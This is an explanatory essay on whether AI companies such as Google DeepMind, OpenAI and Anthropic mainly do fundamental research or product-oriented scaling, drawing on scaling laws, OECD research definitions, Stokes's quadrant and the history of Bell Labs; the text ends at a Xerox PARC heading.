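# Do AI labs mainly do fundamental research or product-oriented scaling?

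## The question and the background it needs

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains its own leading artificial intelligence models. The best known are Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three present themselves as research organizations and employ many scientists, but they also sell chatbots, coding tools and access to their models. Most of what the public sees from them is a larger or better model every few months. Observers disagree about how much of the work behind those models is fundamental research, which seeks new general knowledge and has an uncertain, often distant payoff. The other view is that the labs mostly do scaling. They improve models by applying methods they already know work with more computing power ("compute"), more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then build products on the result. The disagreement matters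 for forecasts because, if further progress needs new ideas, it may depend on whether the labs are funding the search for them.

An October 2025 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who worry about the long-term effects of AI, set the two views against each other. In *Yarrow's Quick takes*, a running thread begun in 2023, Yarrow Bouchard (2023) asked on October 17, 2025 whether the bursting of an AI investment bubble would change people's minds about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. By October 21 she had moved the question to its own discussion, *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change*. She argued that investors were counting on large productivity gains from large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, and that these gains were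 not arriving. She also thought that scaling was running out, because each tenfold increase in compute improved models less than the one before and cost an increasingly unwieldy sum, and because the supply of training text was limited. Bouchard is extremely skeptical about AGI and puts the chance of it arriving within a decade well below 0.01 percent. Models improved a great deal in the year after she wrote, so the thread has aged poorly as a forecast, but the dispute about research in its replies has held up better.

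The question arose when a commenter took the investment in AI as a good sign. Several rich companies were competing, so if anyone in or near them had a good idea for building AGI, the money to try it was there. A skeptic asked whether that money was for research or for scaling, and distinguished risky, exploratory work that is slow to produce results from research that a company can quickly turn into a product. The commenter found the category "a bit fuzzy" but thought the answer was fairly clear: the labs were "doing a bit of everything." The commenter cited DeepMind, which worked on its Gemini models, basic science, and AI theory and safety, and had published thousands of papers, and added that a significant part of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic would surely count too. The skeptic replied that about 99 percent of the capital invested in AI over the previous three years had gone toward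 making products out of language models, but called this a "vague impression" and said that the companies were too secretive for outsiders to know.

Neither side had measured anything. The optimist's case is decent for DeepMind, which publishes, but is little more than confidence for the other two labs. The 99 percent figure is based on remarks by a handful of well-known researchers, and it is a share of capital, much of which buys buildings and chips. The same chips can run experiments and serve customers, so the figure cannot be read as a share of research effort. The skeptical side's argument from incentives deserves more attention than the number. If Anthropic's leaders expect to reach AGI in 2026 or 2027 mainly by scaling language models, they would have little reason, except as a hedge, to pay for unrelated basic research that could not become a product for at least three years. That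 seems right about unrelated research, but the argument assumes that fundamental research has to be about something other than language models. A general theory of why language models work would be fundamental by any ordinary standard.

### How a model is made

Telling research from scaling requires some idea of what the staff of a lab do between one model and the next.

AI labs start with small experiments. A team that wants to change the network's design, the mix of training text or the learning procedure tries the change on models far smaller than the one it plans to sell, because a full-sized trial would cost too much. Most changes fail. The team keeps those that help and tests them at several sizes to check that the benefit does not disappear as the model grows.

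In the next stage, pretraining, software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The *loss* is the average error in these predictions, so a lower loss means better prediction. A network that learns to predict textbooks, arguments and computer code well also gains considerable general ability.

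A pretrained network can continue text but is not yet a useful assistant. In post-training, engineers train it further on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning: the model attempts many tasks, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, a skeptical forum post from November 2025, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that labs mainly scaled pretraining from 2020 to 2023 and turned to reinforcement learning in 2024. The post also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that labs initially spent so little on reinforcement learning that they could multiply it many times over and barely change the total cost. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, scaling it further raises the total sharply: with one unit spent on each, a tenfold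 increase in reinforcement learning takes the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. Ord read a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI as a sign that its Grok 4 model had reached that point by July 2025.

The *final training run* is the full-scale pass through these stages that produces the model a lab releases. Everything before it counts as research and development in the accounting sense, including large models that are never released. Inference is running the finished model after release, mostly for customers. A lab pays for training once per model and for inference every time a customer asks a question.

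If a lab does any fundamental research, most of it will be among the lab's experiments, but those experiments are not necessarily fundamental research. One team may compare forty settings of a training program to find the one that wastes the least compute, while another tries to work out why networks generalize to cases outside their training data. Both teams use the same chips and write similar code, and an outsider could not use the electricity bill to tell them apart.

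### Scaling laws

Labs are willing to bet enormous sums on a final training run because the loss falls in a regular way as the run grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, fitted simple curves to the loss as a function of parameters, data and compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

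$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is compute, $L_{\infty}$ is the loss that would remain however much compute was used, $A$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ is the exponent that sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. In many experiments with language models $\alpha$ is small, so a modest fall in loss requires a very large increase in compute.

The following example uses invented but reasonable numbers. A model has 1 billion parameters and trains on 20 billion tokens of text. A common rule of thumb, which *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) also uses, puts training compute at about six operations per parameter per token, so this model needs 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Suppose its loss is 2.70, of which 1.70 is the floor, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the part above the floor by 10⁻⁰·¹,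 or about 0.79.

| Compute, relative to the first run | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.49 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 2.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 2.20 |

Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text takes a hundred times the compute, as in the third row. Halving the reducible part of the loss takes about a thousand times the compute. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 7 percent in the first row to about 11 percent in the last.

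Bouchard complains that each tenfold increase brings a smaller improvement than the one before. This is true of the loss, and was already true in 2020, because it follows from the formula. It may not be true of usefulness, because a small fall in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do, and the formula doesn't relate the two.

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that researchers usually measure these curves with the network design and training data held constant, and that the fitted numbers can change with the type of network and the range of sizes. Scaling moves a lab along one curve, while a better design or a better selection of text moves it to a lower curve, where the same compute gives a smaller loss. Some of those shifts come from deep ideas and others from removing duplicate web pages, so a lower curve is evidence of research and development in general and only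 sometimes of fundamental research.

Researchers also still disagree about why scaling curves have the shape they do. One natural guess is that the curves inherit it from language, where word frequencies follow a similar law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) tested small networks on data with no such pattern, using random walks on a random graph of 8,000 points and 50,000 links. The loss still followed a power law. For loss against model size, a power law fitted with about a seventh of the squared error of the best exponential curve. This casts doubt on the guess, although these were two-layer toy networks and do not show what happens in a commercial model. Such work is fundamental research by almost any definition, and its subject is scaling. The 2020 work by Kaplan and colleagues was similar, but it also showed a company how to spend its money. Several of those researchers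 went on to found Anthropic.

### The three companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, the company's other large AI group, to form Google DeepMind. The lab is a division of Google, which Alphabet owns, and has no separate shareholders. Its stated purpose is to build AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity. Its Gemini models reach customers through Google's search engine, office software and cloud business. In May 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Omni, a new version of its Antigravity programming tool and a set of Gemini tools for science within days of one another. In September it released a weather model and a map of the predicted effects of every single-letter change in human DNA.

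OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit. It added a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money for compute, and in October 2025 turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation, and Microsoft is a major shareholder. OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT, coding agents, and access to its GPT models for other companies' software. Its stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

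Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is also a public benefit corporation, and a trust whose members own no shares in it can elect directors. Anthropic sells its Claude models, mostly to businesses and programmers. It calls itself an AI safety and research company and says its purpose is to make the arrival of very powerful AI safe for the world.

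*Stop calling them labs*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the word "lab" for any of these organizations. It argues that laboratories do not have hundreds of millions of users, employ lobbyists or announce capital projects worth many billions, and that nobody called Facebook or Amazon a lab although both employed many researchers. The post suggests "AI companies" instead, but allows that there are real laboratories *inside* them. This is persuasive as a point about public relations, and "lab" survives mostly out of habit. But a company's revenue is weak evidence of what its researchers do, and the post leaves open how large the laboratories inside these companies are.

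### Share, amount and the source of progress

"Do the labs mainly do fundamental research?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ. It can be about *share*, the fraction of a lab's total effort that goes to fundamental research. It can be about *amount*, how much fundamental research the lab does in people, money or compute. Or it can be about *the source of progress*, whether recent models got better because of fundamental research or because of scale and engineering.

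As a company grows, the share of its spending that goes to fundamental research can fall while the amount rises. For example, a young lab might spend $200 million a year, with 50 percent, or $100 million, going to fundamental research. If it later spends $50 billion a year and only 1 percent goes to fundamental research, it would still be spending $500 million on that research. A former employee could then be right that the lab has turned into a product company, even if a spokesman is also right that it has never done more basic science.

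The source of progress is another separate question. A lab could fund a great deal of fundamental research and still owe its latest model to more chips or to an idea that a university published. Fundamental research can also take ten years to produce useful results, so a lab's latest model is a poor measure of its current research.

People in the forum thread switch between these meanings. The 99 percent figure is a claim about share. The same commenter then doubted that fundamental AI research was any easier to fund than it had been three years earlier, which is a claim about amount. "A bit of everything" specifies neither, since it would describe even a lab that gave 1 percent of its effort to theory. Someone also cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that most of OpenAI's research-and-development compute in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models, not to final training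 runs. The skeptical side replied, correctly, that compute for experiments is not the same as compute for fundamental research.

The thread also mixes research *into* AI with research in other fields done *with* AI. The optimist counted DeepMind's basic science, while the skeptical side had asked about fundamental AI research. Biologists may well learn something general about the genome from Google DeepMind's DNA map. It isn't obvious that the map helps anyone build a better language model, although a method invented for one purpose sometimes serves the other. Someone who wants to know whether the labs add to human knowledge should count both kinds of research. For forecasting AI progress, research into AI matters most, but it is harder to see. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a post that sorted the labs' blog posts by topic, noted that DeepMind does far more science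 outside its main models than the other labs do, and that none of the labs publish most of their work on making language models more capable. They can publish science freely, so a reader who judged them by their publications would see much of the biology but little of the work that goes into the next model.

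## What counts as fundamental research

Government statisticians have distinguished research from product work for decades, because governments want to know how much of each their companies do. Most rich countries take their definitions from the *Frascati Manual 2015*, a statistical handbook from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The definitions have barely changed in more than half a century, so nobody wrote them with AI labs in mind.

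### The official definitions

The manual divides research and development into three types. Basic research, the official name for fundamental research, is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about the foundations of phenomena and facts, "without any particular application or use in view." Applied research is also original investigation, but with a specific practical aim. Experimental development draws on research and practical experience, and adds some new knowledge, to make new products or processes or improve existing ones.

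In one of the manual's examples, from chemistry, studying how a class of reactions behaves under various conditions is basic research. Adjusting one of those reactions until it yields a plastic with the desired strength is applied research. Experimental development then takes the process from the laboratory bench to larger quantities, which the manual calls "scaling up." In a close parallel, an AI lab might study how networks learn, look for a training method that makes them better at mathematics, and then run that method with far more compute.

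Work must meet five criteria to count as research and development of any type. It must be novel, which for a company means seeking findings that are new to it and not already in use in its industry. It must be creative, which rules out routine changes. Either the outcome or the time and money needed to reach it must be uncertain. The work must be systematic, with a plan, a budget and records. Finally, other people must be able to reproduce the result or put it to use. A company can still keep its results secret, as long as it records them so that its own researchers can build on them.

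All five criteria apply to experimental development as much as to basic research, so a project can be new and uncertain without being fundamental. The OECD distinguishes the three types of R&D mainly by the expected use of the results, but also by how soon they could be applied and in how wide a range of fields. It recommends assessing each project on these points, because the same staff in the same unit may do all three types of work.

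The manual also divides basic research into two kinds. People do *pure* basic research to advance knowledge and make no effort to apply it. They do *oriented* basic research expecting it to provide a broad base of knowledge for solving present or future problems. If an AI company wants better networks and pays someone to find out why networks generalize, that is oriented basic research, as long as nobody has a particular application in mind.

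### Bush's line and Stokes's grid

The idea that basic research has no practical aim is influential largely because of Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the US government's main research office during the Second World War. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) told the president that basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends." In his account, basic research builds general knowledge, applied research uses it to solve particular problems, and new products follow. Later writers called this the linear model.

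Bush expected companies to be good at the later steps and bad at the first, because commercial pressure and preset goals hinder discovery. He reported that US industry's research spending rose from $116 million in 1930 to $240 million in 1940, and described almost all of it as applied. He also admitted that the figures rested on arbitrary definitions, so the measurement problem already existed when he set out his theory.

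Bush would see an AI lab as an industrial laboratory with an enormous budget. He would expect it to rely mostly on ideas from universities, though he allowed for "some notable exceptions." He would also warn that its products would eventually stagnate if nobody produced new ideas. Skeptics of the labs hold roughly this view today. Its weakness is that it counts any practical aim against a project, so a company could hardly qualify as doing fundamental research, whatever its scientists discovered.

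In *Completing the Bush Model*, an essay on the argument of his 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*, the political scientist Donald Stokes objected to placing research on a line from basic to applied, because many great scientists had sought understanding and usefulness at the same time. Louis Pasteur helped to found microbiology through his work on spoiled wine, diseased silkworms and rabies, so he belongs at both ends of the line. Stokes replaced the line with two questions, whether the work seeks fundamental understanding and whether a use inspires it.

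| | No use in view | Use in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr's model of the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | Stokes gave this box no name, but said it was not empty | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison's electric light) |

Stokes was fairer to Bush than many of Bush's critics were. He pointed out that Bush saw the search for general laws as the mark of basic research, and never meant his remark about practical ends as a definition.

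An AI lab would have little research in Bohr's box and a great deal in Edison's, so the question is how much it has in Pasteur's. Stokes tells two stories that show the difference between Edison's box and Pasteur's. Edison once heated a filament in a vacuum, observed a strange effect, wrote it in his notebook and went back to electric lighting. If he had pursued it, he might have shared the credit for discovering the electron. Irving Langmuir, by contrast, became fascinated by the surfaces of General Electric's electronic components, which no scientist had seen until the technology existed. His study of them won a Nobel Prize and gave the company valuable patents.

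Like the surfaces Langmuir studied, large language models exist only because somebody built them, and the people best placed to study the largest ones often work for the builder. When a lab's engineers notice odd behavior in a model, they are closer to Langmuir if they stop to find out why it happens, and closer to Edison if they just patch it.

### What accountants and regulators count

Company accounts use a far broader definition of research and development. *Definitions of Research and Development*, a compilation by the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, gives several official definitions, including the one in US accounting standards. Under those standards, research is a planned search for new knowledge in the hope that it will help create or improve a product. Development turns knowledge into a plan or design, and includes testing alternatives, building prototypes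 and the engineering that gets a product ready for manufacture. The standards exclude quality control, routine refinement of existing products and adapting a product to one customer's needs.

Even the "research" half of this definition includes the hope that the work will lead to products. A lab could therefore follow the rules and report billions of dollars of research and development without doing any fundamental research.

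US tax rules are broader than the accounting standards in some respects. The tax test is whether an activity is meant to remove uncertainty about how to develop or improve a product, regardless of how technologically advanced the product is. The tax rules also count the cost of obtaining a patent, including lawyers' fees, which the accounting standards leave out.

The US government's survey of businesses is closer to the Frascati definitions, but it describes basic research as work "without specific immediate commercial applications or uses." Because of the word "immediate," a lab could call its interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, basic in the survey even if it expected the work to help sell more reliable models in five years. Under the Frascati wording, some of the same work would count as applied research because the lab had an application in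 view.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar problem. It exempts AI systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, but it gives product-oriented research a more limited exemption and defines neither kind of research. A legal commentary, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), looks to EU chemicals law for guidance. That law counts work as scientific research only if it is done under controlled conditions and with less than one tonne of a substance a year. The official guidance on the law classes scaling up a production process as product-oriented research.

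By that analogy, small experiments with neural networks would be scientific research, but a very large training run would not. Size is a poor guide to whether anyone learns something general, though it is a sensible limit for a regulator worried about toxic spills. Particle physicists, for example, need enormous machines to do pure science. Pistillo also notes that the EU's data protection law defines scientific research much more broadly, including technological development and privately funded work.

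A company's industry code is even less helpful. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its preparations to sell shares to the public, lists its primary industry code as 7372 (prepackaged software). The code describes what Anthropic sells reasonably well but doesn't show what its researchers do.

### Six tests

People who argue about the labs tend to rely on one of six informal tests and rarely cite these documents. Most of the tests resemble something in the official definitions.

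The researcher's *aim* is the most established criterion, since the OECD, Bush and Stokes all use it in some form. It can be determined before the results arrive, so an accidental discovery does not turn product engineering into fundamental research. But outsiders cannot observe aims, and insiders may have different aims for the same project. A physicist working on scaling laws may want to know why the curves are so regular, while the manager who approves the compute wants to know how large a model to build.

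People also describe their aims differently to suit the listener. Science|Business' *Yes, but what do you mean by basic research?* (2006) reports on sociologist Jane Calvert's interviews with 49 researchers and policy makers in the United States and Britain. Interviewees often defined basic research one way and then used the term in another. One spoke of quickly bringing up the word "basic" with business people so that they would not expect a patent soon. AI labs have at least as much reason to vary their language, because job candidates may want to hear about science and investors about sales.

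Job titles do not reliably show which work is fundamental research. According to *The AI Roles Continuum* (2026), engineers at the labs often do novel work and scientists help deploy models, and Anthropic has a single technical staff for both. A better test is what the project's managers would have accepted as success. If they would have been satisfied with a clear explanation and no improvement in the model, the project's purpose was to gain knowledge.

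*Generality* is easier to judge, because anyone who can read the result can ask how far it applies. It also fits the OECD's question about the range of fields. But nobody may know how general a result is until years later. Generality is also harder to judge in AI, because one model does thousands of jobs and almost any improvement to it has wide effects. Fixing a fault in the training software might improve translation, coding and legal advice, but the engineer who fixed it has learned about one piece of software. The test works only if it is applied to the knowledge gained, regardless of how many uses the product has.

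Uncertainty appeals to many people as a test of research because they feel that real research should be able to fail. The test screens out routine work, but it can't separate fundamental research from development, since a new aircraft engine can also fail. For software, the OECD counts only scientific or technological uncertainty, which excludes uncertainty about whether customers will like a feature that a company already knows how to build.

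The skeptic in the forum exchange relied on *time to payoff*, with a threshold of about three years. This is one of the OECD's two supporting questions, and it is useful because impatient companies find long projects hard to fund. Bush went further and held that research stops being basic if its backers expect immediate results. In a fast-moving field, however, a deep finding can have practical uses almost at once. OpenAI trained GPT-3 within months of the 2020 scaling-law paper. Slow work can also be thoroughly practical. One of Calvert's interviewees, as Science|Business reports, described officials moving nuclear fusion from "applied" to "basic" because a power station was so far off. The change also spared the program from having to show practical results soon.

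The test of *novelty against known methods* is whether a competent specialist could have got the same result with techniques everyone already had. It identifies expensive repetition well, and outsiders can apply it by checking the published literature. It handles trivial novelty poorly. Perhaps nobody has trained a network on exactly 13 percent legal documents, but doing so would hardly be a discovery. The test also works badly when companies keep secrets, because three labs might find the same trick independently and each believe it was first.

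*Openness* is a popular criterion because publications are easy to count, and DeepMind's long list of papers was the optimist's best evidence. The OECD observes that scientists usually publish basic research, and publication lets other people check a result and build on it. But these are facts about what happens to knowledge after someone has found it. A company can prove a theorem and keep it secret, or publish the code for a shopping assistant, so publication alone doesn't show that research is fundamental.

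Labs may even be most secretive about their most fundamental work. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the most fundamental problem with current models was that they generalize far worse than people do. He said he had many opinions about the machine learning principle involved, but declined to share them because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely." If those ideas are good, a count of publications would miss them.

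### Eight cases

The table applies the tests to eight pieces of work from AI labs. "Yes" means a test points toward fundamental research. The entries are judgments about the original work at the time, and some could reasonably go the other way.

| Case | Aim is general knowledge | General result | Uncertain result | Distant payoff | Beyond known methods | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
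| Scaling-law papers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training from human feedback | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Varies by lab |
| Tuning a data mixture | No | No | Slightly | No | No | Rarely |
| Interpretability work on model internals | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| AlphaFold | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
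| A chatbot memory feature | No | No | No | No | No | Rarely |

The classification of the memory feature and the data mixture hardly changes from one definition to another. A memory feature stores notes from earlier conversations and gives them to the model in later ones. The Frascati Manual excludes adding user functions to existing software from research and development altogether, unless the work depends on a technological advance. Under the accounting standards, the same feature might well count as research and development because it significantly improves a product.

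Tuning a data mixture means adjusting the proportions of web pages, books, code and other text in the training data. The closest example in the OECD's manual is a factory adjusting its automatic welding equipment to find the fastest and most efficient settings, which the OECD does not count as research and development. Tuning a data mixture is slightly closer to research than that, because the best proportions can be hard to predict. Developing a new general method for predicting them would be applied research.

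The transformer is the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its inventors were mainly trying to build a better and faster machine translation system, so judged by their aim, it was mostly applied research. But the design turned out to work for text, images, proteins and much else, so it looks fundamental if judged by the generality of the result.

Knowing which method a lab uses isn't enough to tell whether it is doing fundamental research, because a method can begin as research and later become routine. One example is training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In 2017 researchers were testing it on simulated robots and video games, and it was far from obvious that it would ever matter to a business. Five years later it was part of ChatGPT, and a lab that collects another million comparisons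 today is following an established procedure.

The case against classifying research by openness is clearest in reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers in areas such as mathematics and programming. OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024 and revealed little about its training. A few months later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek published an account of how it trained its own reasoning model, R1. Classifying by openness would put these two apparently similar projects in different classes because one company wrote a paper. Classified by aim, both were applied research, since both companies wanted models that would score better on hard problems.

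Research on scaling laws and interpretability looks fundamental by most of the tests, but each has one weak point. The scaling-law papers fail the test of time to payoff, which seems to me a reason to doubt the test.

 Interpretability is weaker on generality, because a finding about the inside of one model may not carry over to the next.

Whether AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, counts as fundamental research depends on the field. Within AI it is applied research, because its builders set out to solve one well-defined problem. It is closer to fundamental research in biology because it gave biologists very general knowledge, although it predicts the shapes without supplying a theory of how proteins fold.

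### Is scaling itself research?

Many people in AI would dispute the distinction drawn so far between doing research and making a model larger. The scaling formula predicts a model's loss but not its abilities. Each new model is the largest of its kind, so its developers have to train and test it to learn what it can do. On this view, a final training run is an experiment with an unknown outcome, so scaling is itself a form of research.

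Patel put a related point to Sutskever. The transformer became the standard design gradually, because it kept working as people trained it with more compute, so a company with fifty promising ideas and too little compute might never learn which was the next transformer. Sutskever accepted the history but doubted that testing an idea requires the largest possible scale. He said that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which is equivalent to perhaps two of today's. He had an interest in saying so because his company had much less money than its rivals, but his example is a good one.

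Scaling up can be an experiment, as the objection says, but the objection wrongly assumes that every experiment is fundamental research. The OECD requires all research and development to involve uncertainty, yet it classes scaling up a chemical process as experimental development. US federal budget rules, as compiled by NCSES, do the same for the first full-scale demonstration of a system if its designers can realistically expect to refine it afterward. A foreseeable improvement from a known recipe is development, however much it costs. Sutskever made a similar point about companies when he told Patel that they love scaling because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources," whereas paying researchers to come up with something is much harder.

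Building a new particle collider differs from training a new AI model, although both are larger versions of known machines, because the collider is built mainly to learn what it will detect. If its builders already knew exactly what that was, they would have little reason to build it. An AI lab that already knew every test score and quirk of its next model would still have to train it, because the lab needs the parameters to serve its customers. Most of the cost of a final training run therefore goes toward producing a model the lab can use, and the lab gains knowledge in the process.

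The Frascati Manual has a rule for such mixed cases. The first of a new line of icebreakers may teach its designers a good deal, but it is also built for practical use, so the OECD counts only the extra cost due to its experimental nature as research and development. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training run costs $1 billion and that the same model would have cost $900 million without the extra measurements and comparison runs. Research and development would then account for $100 million, and fundamental research for some part of that.

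A lab could argue that a new model is a prototype, and the manual normally counts building and testing prototypes as R&D. With software, the prototype and the finished product can be the same file, so it is not clear which rule applies. The icebreaker rule fits better where the recipe is well established, and the prototype rule where much of it is new, but the work is development under either rule.

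The objection is right on two points. Training models at many sizes to learn how size affects them, as Kaplan and colleagues did, is research. An ordinary training run may also produce a result nobody expected, and a serious attempt to explain that result would be fundamental research, though the run itself would not. New training recipes are harder to classify. Sutskever found it "a little bit ambiguous" whether a whole new way of training models should count as scaling or as a better use of resources. It is sensible to count finding the recipe as research of some kind, and multiplying the compute once the recipe works as scaling.

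### A working rule

A project counts as fundamental research if it mainly aims to produce knowledge that would hold beyond the model or product at hand, and if people who knew the existing methods could not have foreseen the answer. Work with a practical use in view, as in Pasteur's box, can qualify, and so can secret work. A long wait for practical results is supporting evidence, but it isn't sufficient. Searching for a new method to meet a specific performance goal is applied research, and using a known recipe to get a foreseeable improvement is experimental development. These categories apply to individual projects because companies, job titles and computer chips all mix the types.

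By this rule, the scaling-law papers and most interpretability work are fundamental. AlphaFold and reinforcement learning for reasoning are applied research into AI, tuning a data mixture is development at most, and the memory feature is ordinary product work. The transformer and the early work on human feedback are borderline between fundamental and applied research, because their inventors had practical goals but also wanted methods that would be useful far beyond those goals. Any estimate of how much fundamental research the labs do should therefore be a range that excludes such cases at the low end and includes them at the high end.

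## What earlier industrial laboratories show

Bell Labs and Xerox PARC, the best-known corporate laboratories before today's AI labs, give some idea of how much fundamental research a company will fund and what makes the company stop.

### Why a company would pay

In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson explained why companies tend to do less fundamental research than is good for society. A company pays the whole cost of a discovery but gets only part of the benefit. Much of the value of a general finding lies in the further research it makes possible, often in other industries, and rivals can use a published finding for free. The payoff may also be too distant or too risky for a company that has to stay in business in the meantime.

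Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs $10 million and eventually brings the economy $40 million in benefits. A company that can use a fifth of the results gets $8 million back, so it should turn the project down, even though the economy would have had a net gain of $30 million. A company with more kinds of product might be able to use two fifths of the results, get $16 million back and go ahead. Nobody can tell in advance where a discovery will be useful, so Nelson expected fundamental research to come mainly from companies with many lines of business. He also thought that a company with little competition could more easily wait. In line with his first expectation, *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2013) found that French firms active in more industries did more basic research between 2000 and 2006.

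Some companies fund basic research even though rivals will benefit. Rosenberg gives several reasons in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (2009, first published in 1990). Being first with a discovery can be valuable even if everyone copies it later. A company also needs good scientists to judge which outside findings matter, and academics talk more freely to people who have something to offer in return. Some fundamental discoveries also happen by accident during practical work. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Labs found the faint radiation left over from the early universe while trying to explain the noise in an antenna built for satellite communication.

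The point about judging outside work has a more formal version. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, assumed that companies do research partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Their model describes the useful knowledge $z_i$ that company $i$ gains as

$$z_i = M_i + \gamma_i\Big(\theta\sum_{j\neq i} M_j + T\Big)$$

where $M_i$ is the company's own research, the sum is its rivals' research, $\theta$ is the fraction of that research that leaks out, and $T$ is knowledge from outside the industry. The company can absorb only a fraction $\gamma_i$ of what is available, and that fraction rises with its own research. If the outside knowledge is worth 100 units, and 5 more units of research raise $\gamma_i$ from 0.10 to 0.20, the company gains 5 units directly and another 10 from other people's work.

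Leaks to rivals discourage research in Nelson's account, but in this model they can also encourage it, because a company has more to learn when more knowledge is in circulation. The net effect could be more or less research, since the company's own findings leak too. The model also covers research and development in general, not fundamental research in particular. A company might absorb much outside knowledge by hiring people who can read new papers and reproduce the results, so the model is a better explanation of why a company employs scientists than of why it would let them do fundamental work.

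### Bell Labs

AT&T and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, owned the Bell Telephone Laboratories. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly and could recover much of the cost of research through telephone charges. Few companies have come closer to Nelson's conditions. AT&T had a secure income, little competition, and a network so large and varied that an advance in almost any branch of physics might improve some part of it.

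Even so, Bell Labs was mostly a development organization. *The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962), a study based on laboratory records and talks with Bell Labs scientists, reported that the lab employed about 11,000 people, a third of them professional scientists and engineers. About 85 percent of those professionals were developing specific devices and systems for the telephone network or the military. The other 15 percent, about 500 people, were research staff, who made up under 5 percent of all employees. Much of their budget went to science with no specific practical objective. An AI lab that put 15 percent of its technical staff on fundamental research would roughly match Bell Labs, and a critic could still correctly call it a development company.

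Those 500 people did important work. Bell Labs scientists founded information theory, built the first practical silicon solar cell, and in 1947 invented the transistor, the small electronic switch and amplifier that computers now depend on. The transistor came out of a semiconductor program that began in 1946. Early project reports gave its purpose as advancing knowledge and did not mention amplifiers, although William Shockley, one of its leaders, badly wanted to build one. When Shockley's first design failed, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain became interested in why. Their experiments on the semiconductor's surface led to the first working transistor, and the three men later shared a Nobel Prize.

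By the working rule in the previous section, the program was fundamental research with a use in mind, although it produced its most famous invention within two years. Commercial success took much longer. When Nelson was writing more than a decade later, vacuum tubes still brought in about twice as much money as transistors.

The freedom of Bell's researchers had limits too. Managers seldom told a scientist what to work on, but they decided whom to hire, and Bell had no geneticists and few organic chemists. If a scientist drifted into a subject that turned out not to interest the company, management eventually asked him to come back or leave. It even asked Karl Jansky, who had discovered radio waves from the Milky Way, to change his line of research. Research staff could build a simple working model of a device, but a separate group then took over its development. By 1950 more people were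 developing the transistor than doing research on it.

Nelson thought this arrangement was sensible because scientists knew better than executives which problems were promising, and because Bell could recruit people who would not have worked at any other industrial laboratory, without paying particularly high salaries. His evidence is one very successful project at a company that was proud of its record, so it cannot show how often similar freedom produced nothing. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) recalls that in 1959 he still half believed that basic researchers take little interest in applications, and that studying the history of the transistor changed his mind.

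Other companies made much of the money from Bell Labs' semiconductor research. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents without royalties and to stay out of most businesses other than telephones. Texas Instruments, Sony and later Intel built large businesses on semiconductors, while AT&T got a better telephone network. The monopoly that had supported the research ended in 1984, when a second antitrust settlement split off the local telephone companies. Bell Labs then passed through a series of owners that faced ordinary competition. One of them, Alcatel-Lucent, ended most of the lab's remaining basic physics research in 2008.

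### Xerox PARC

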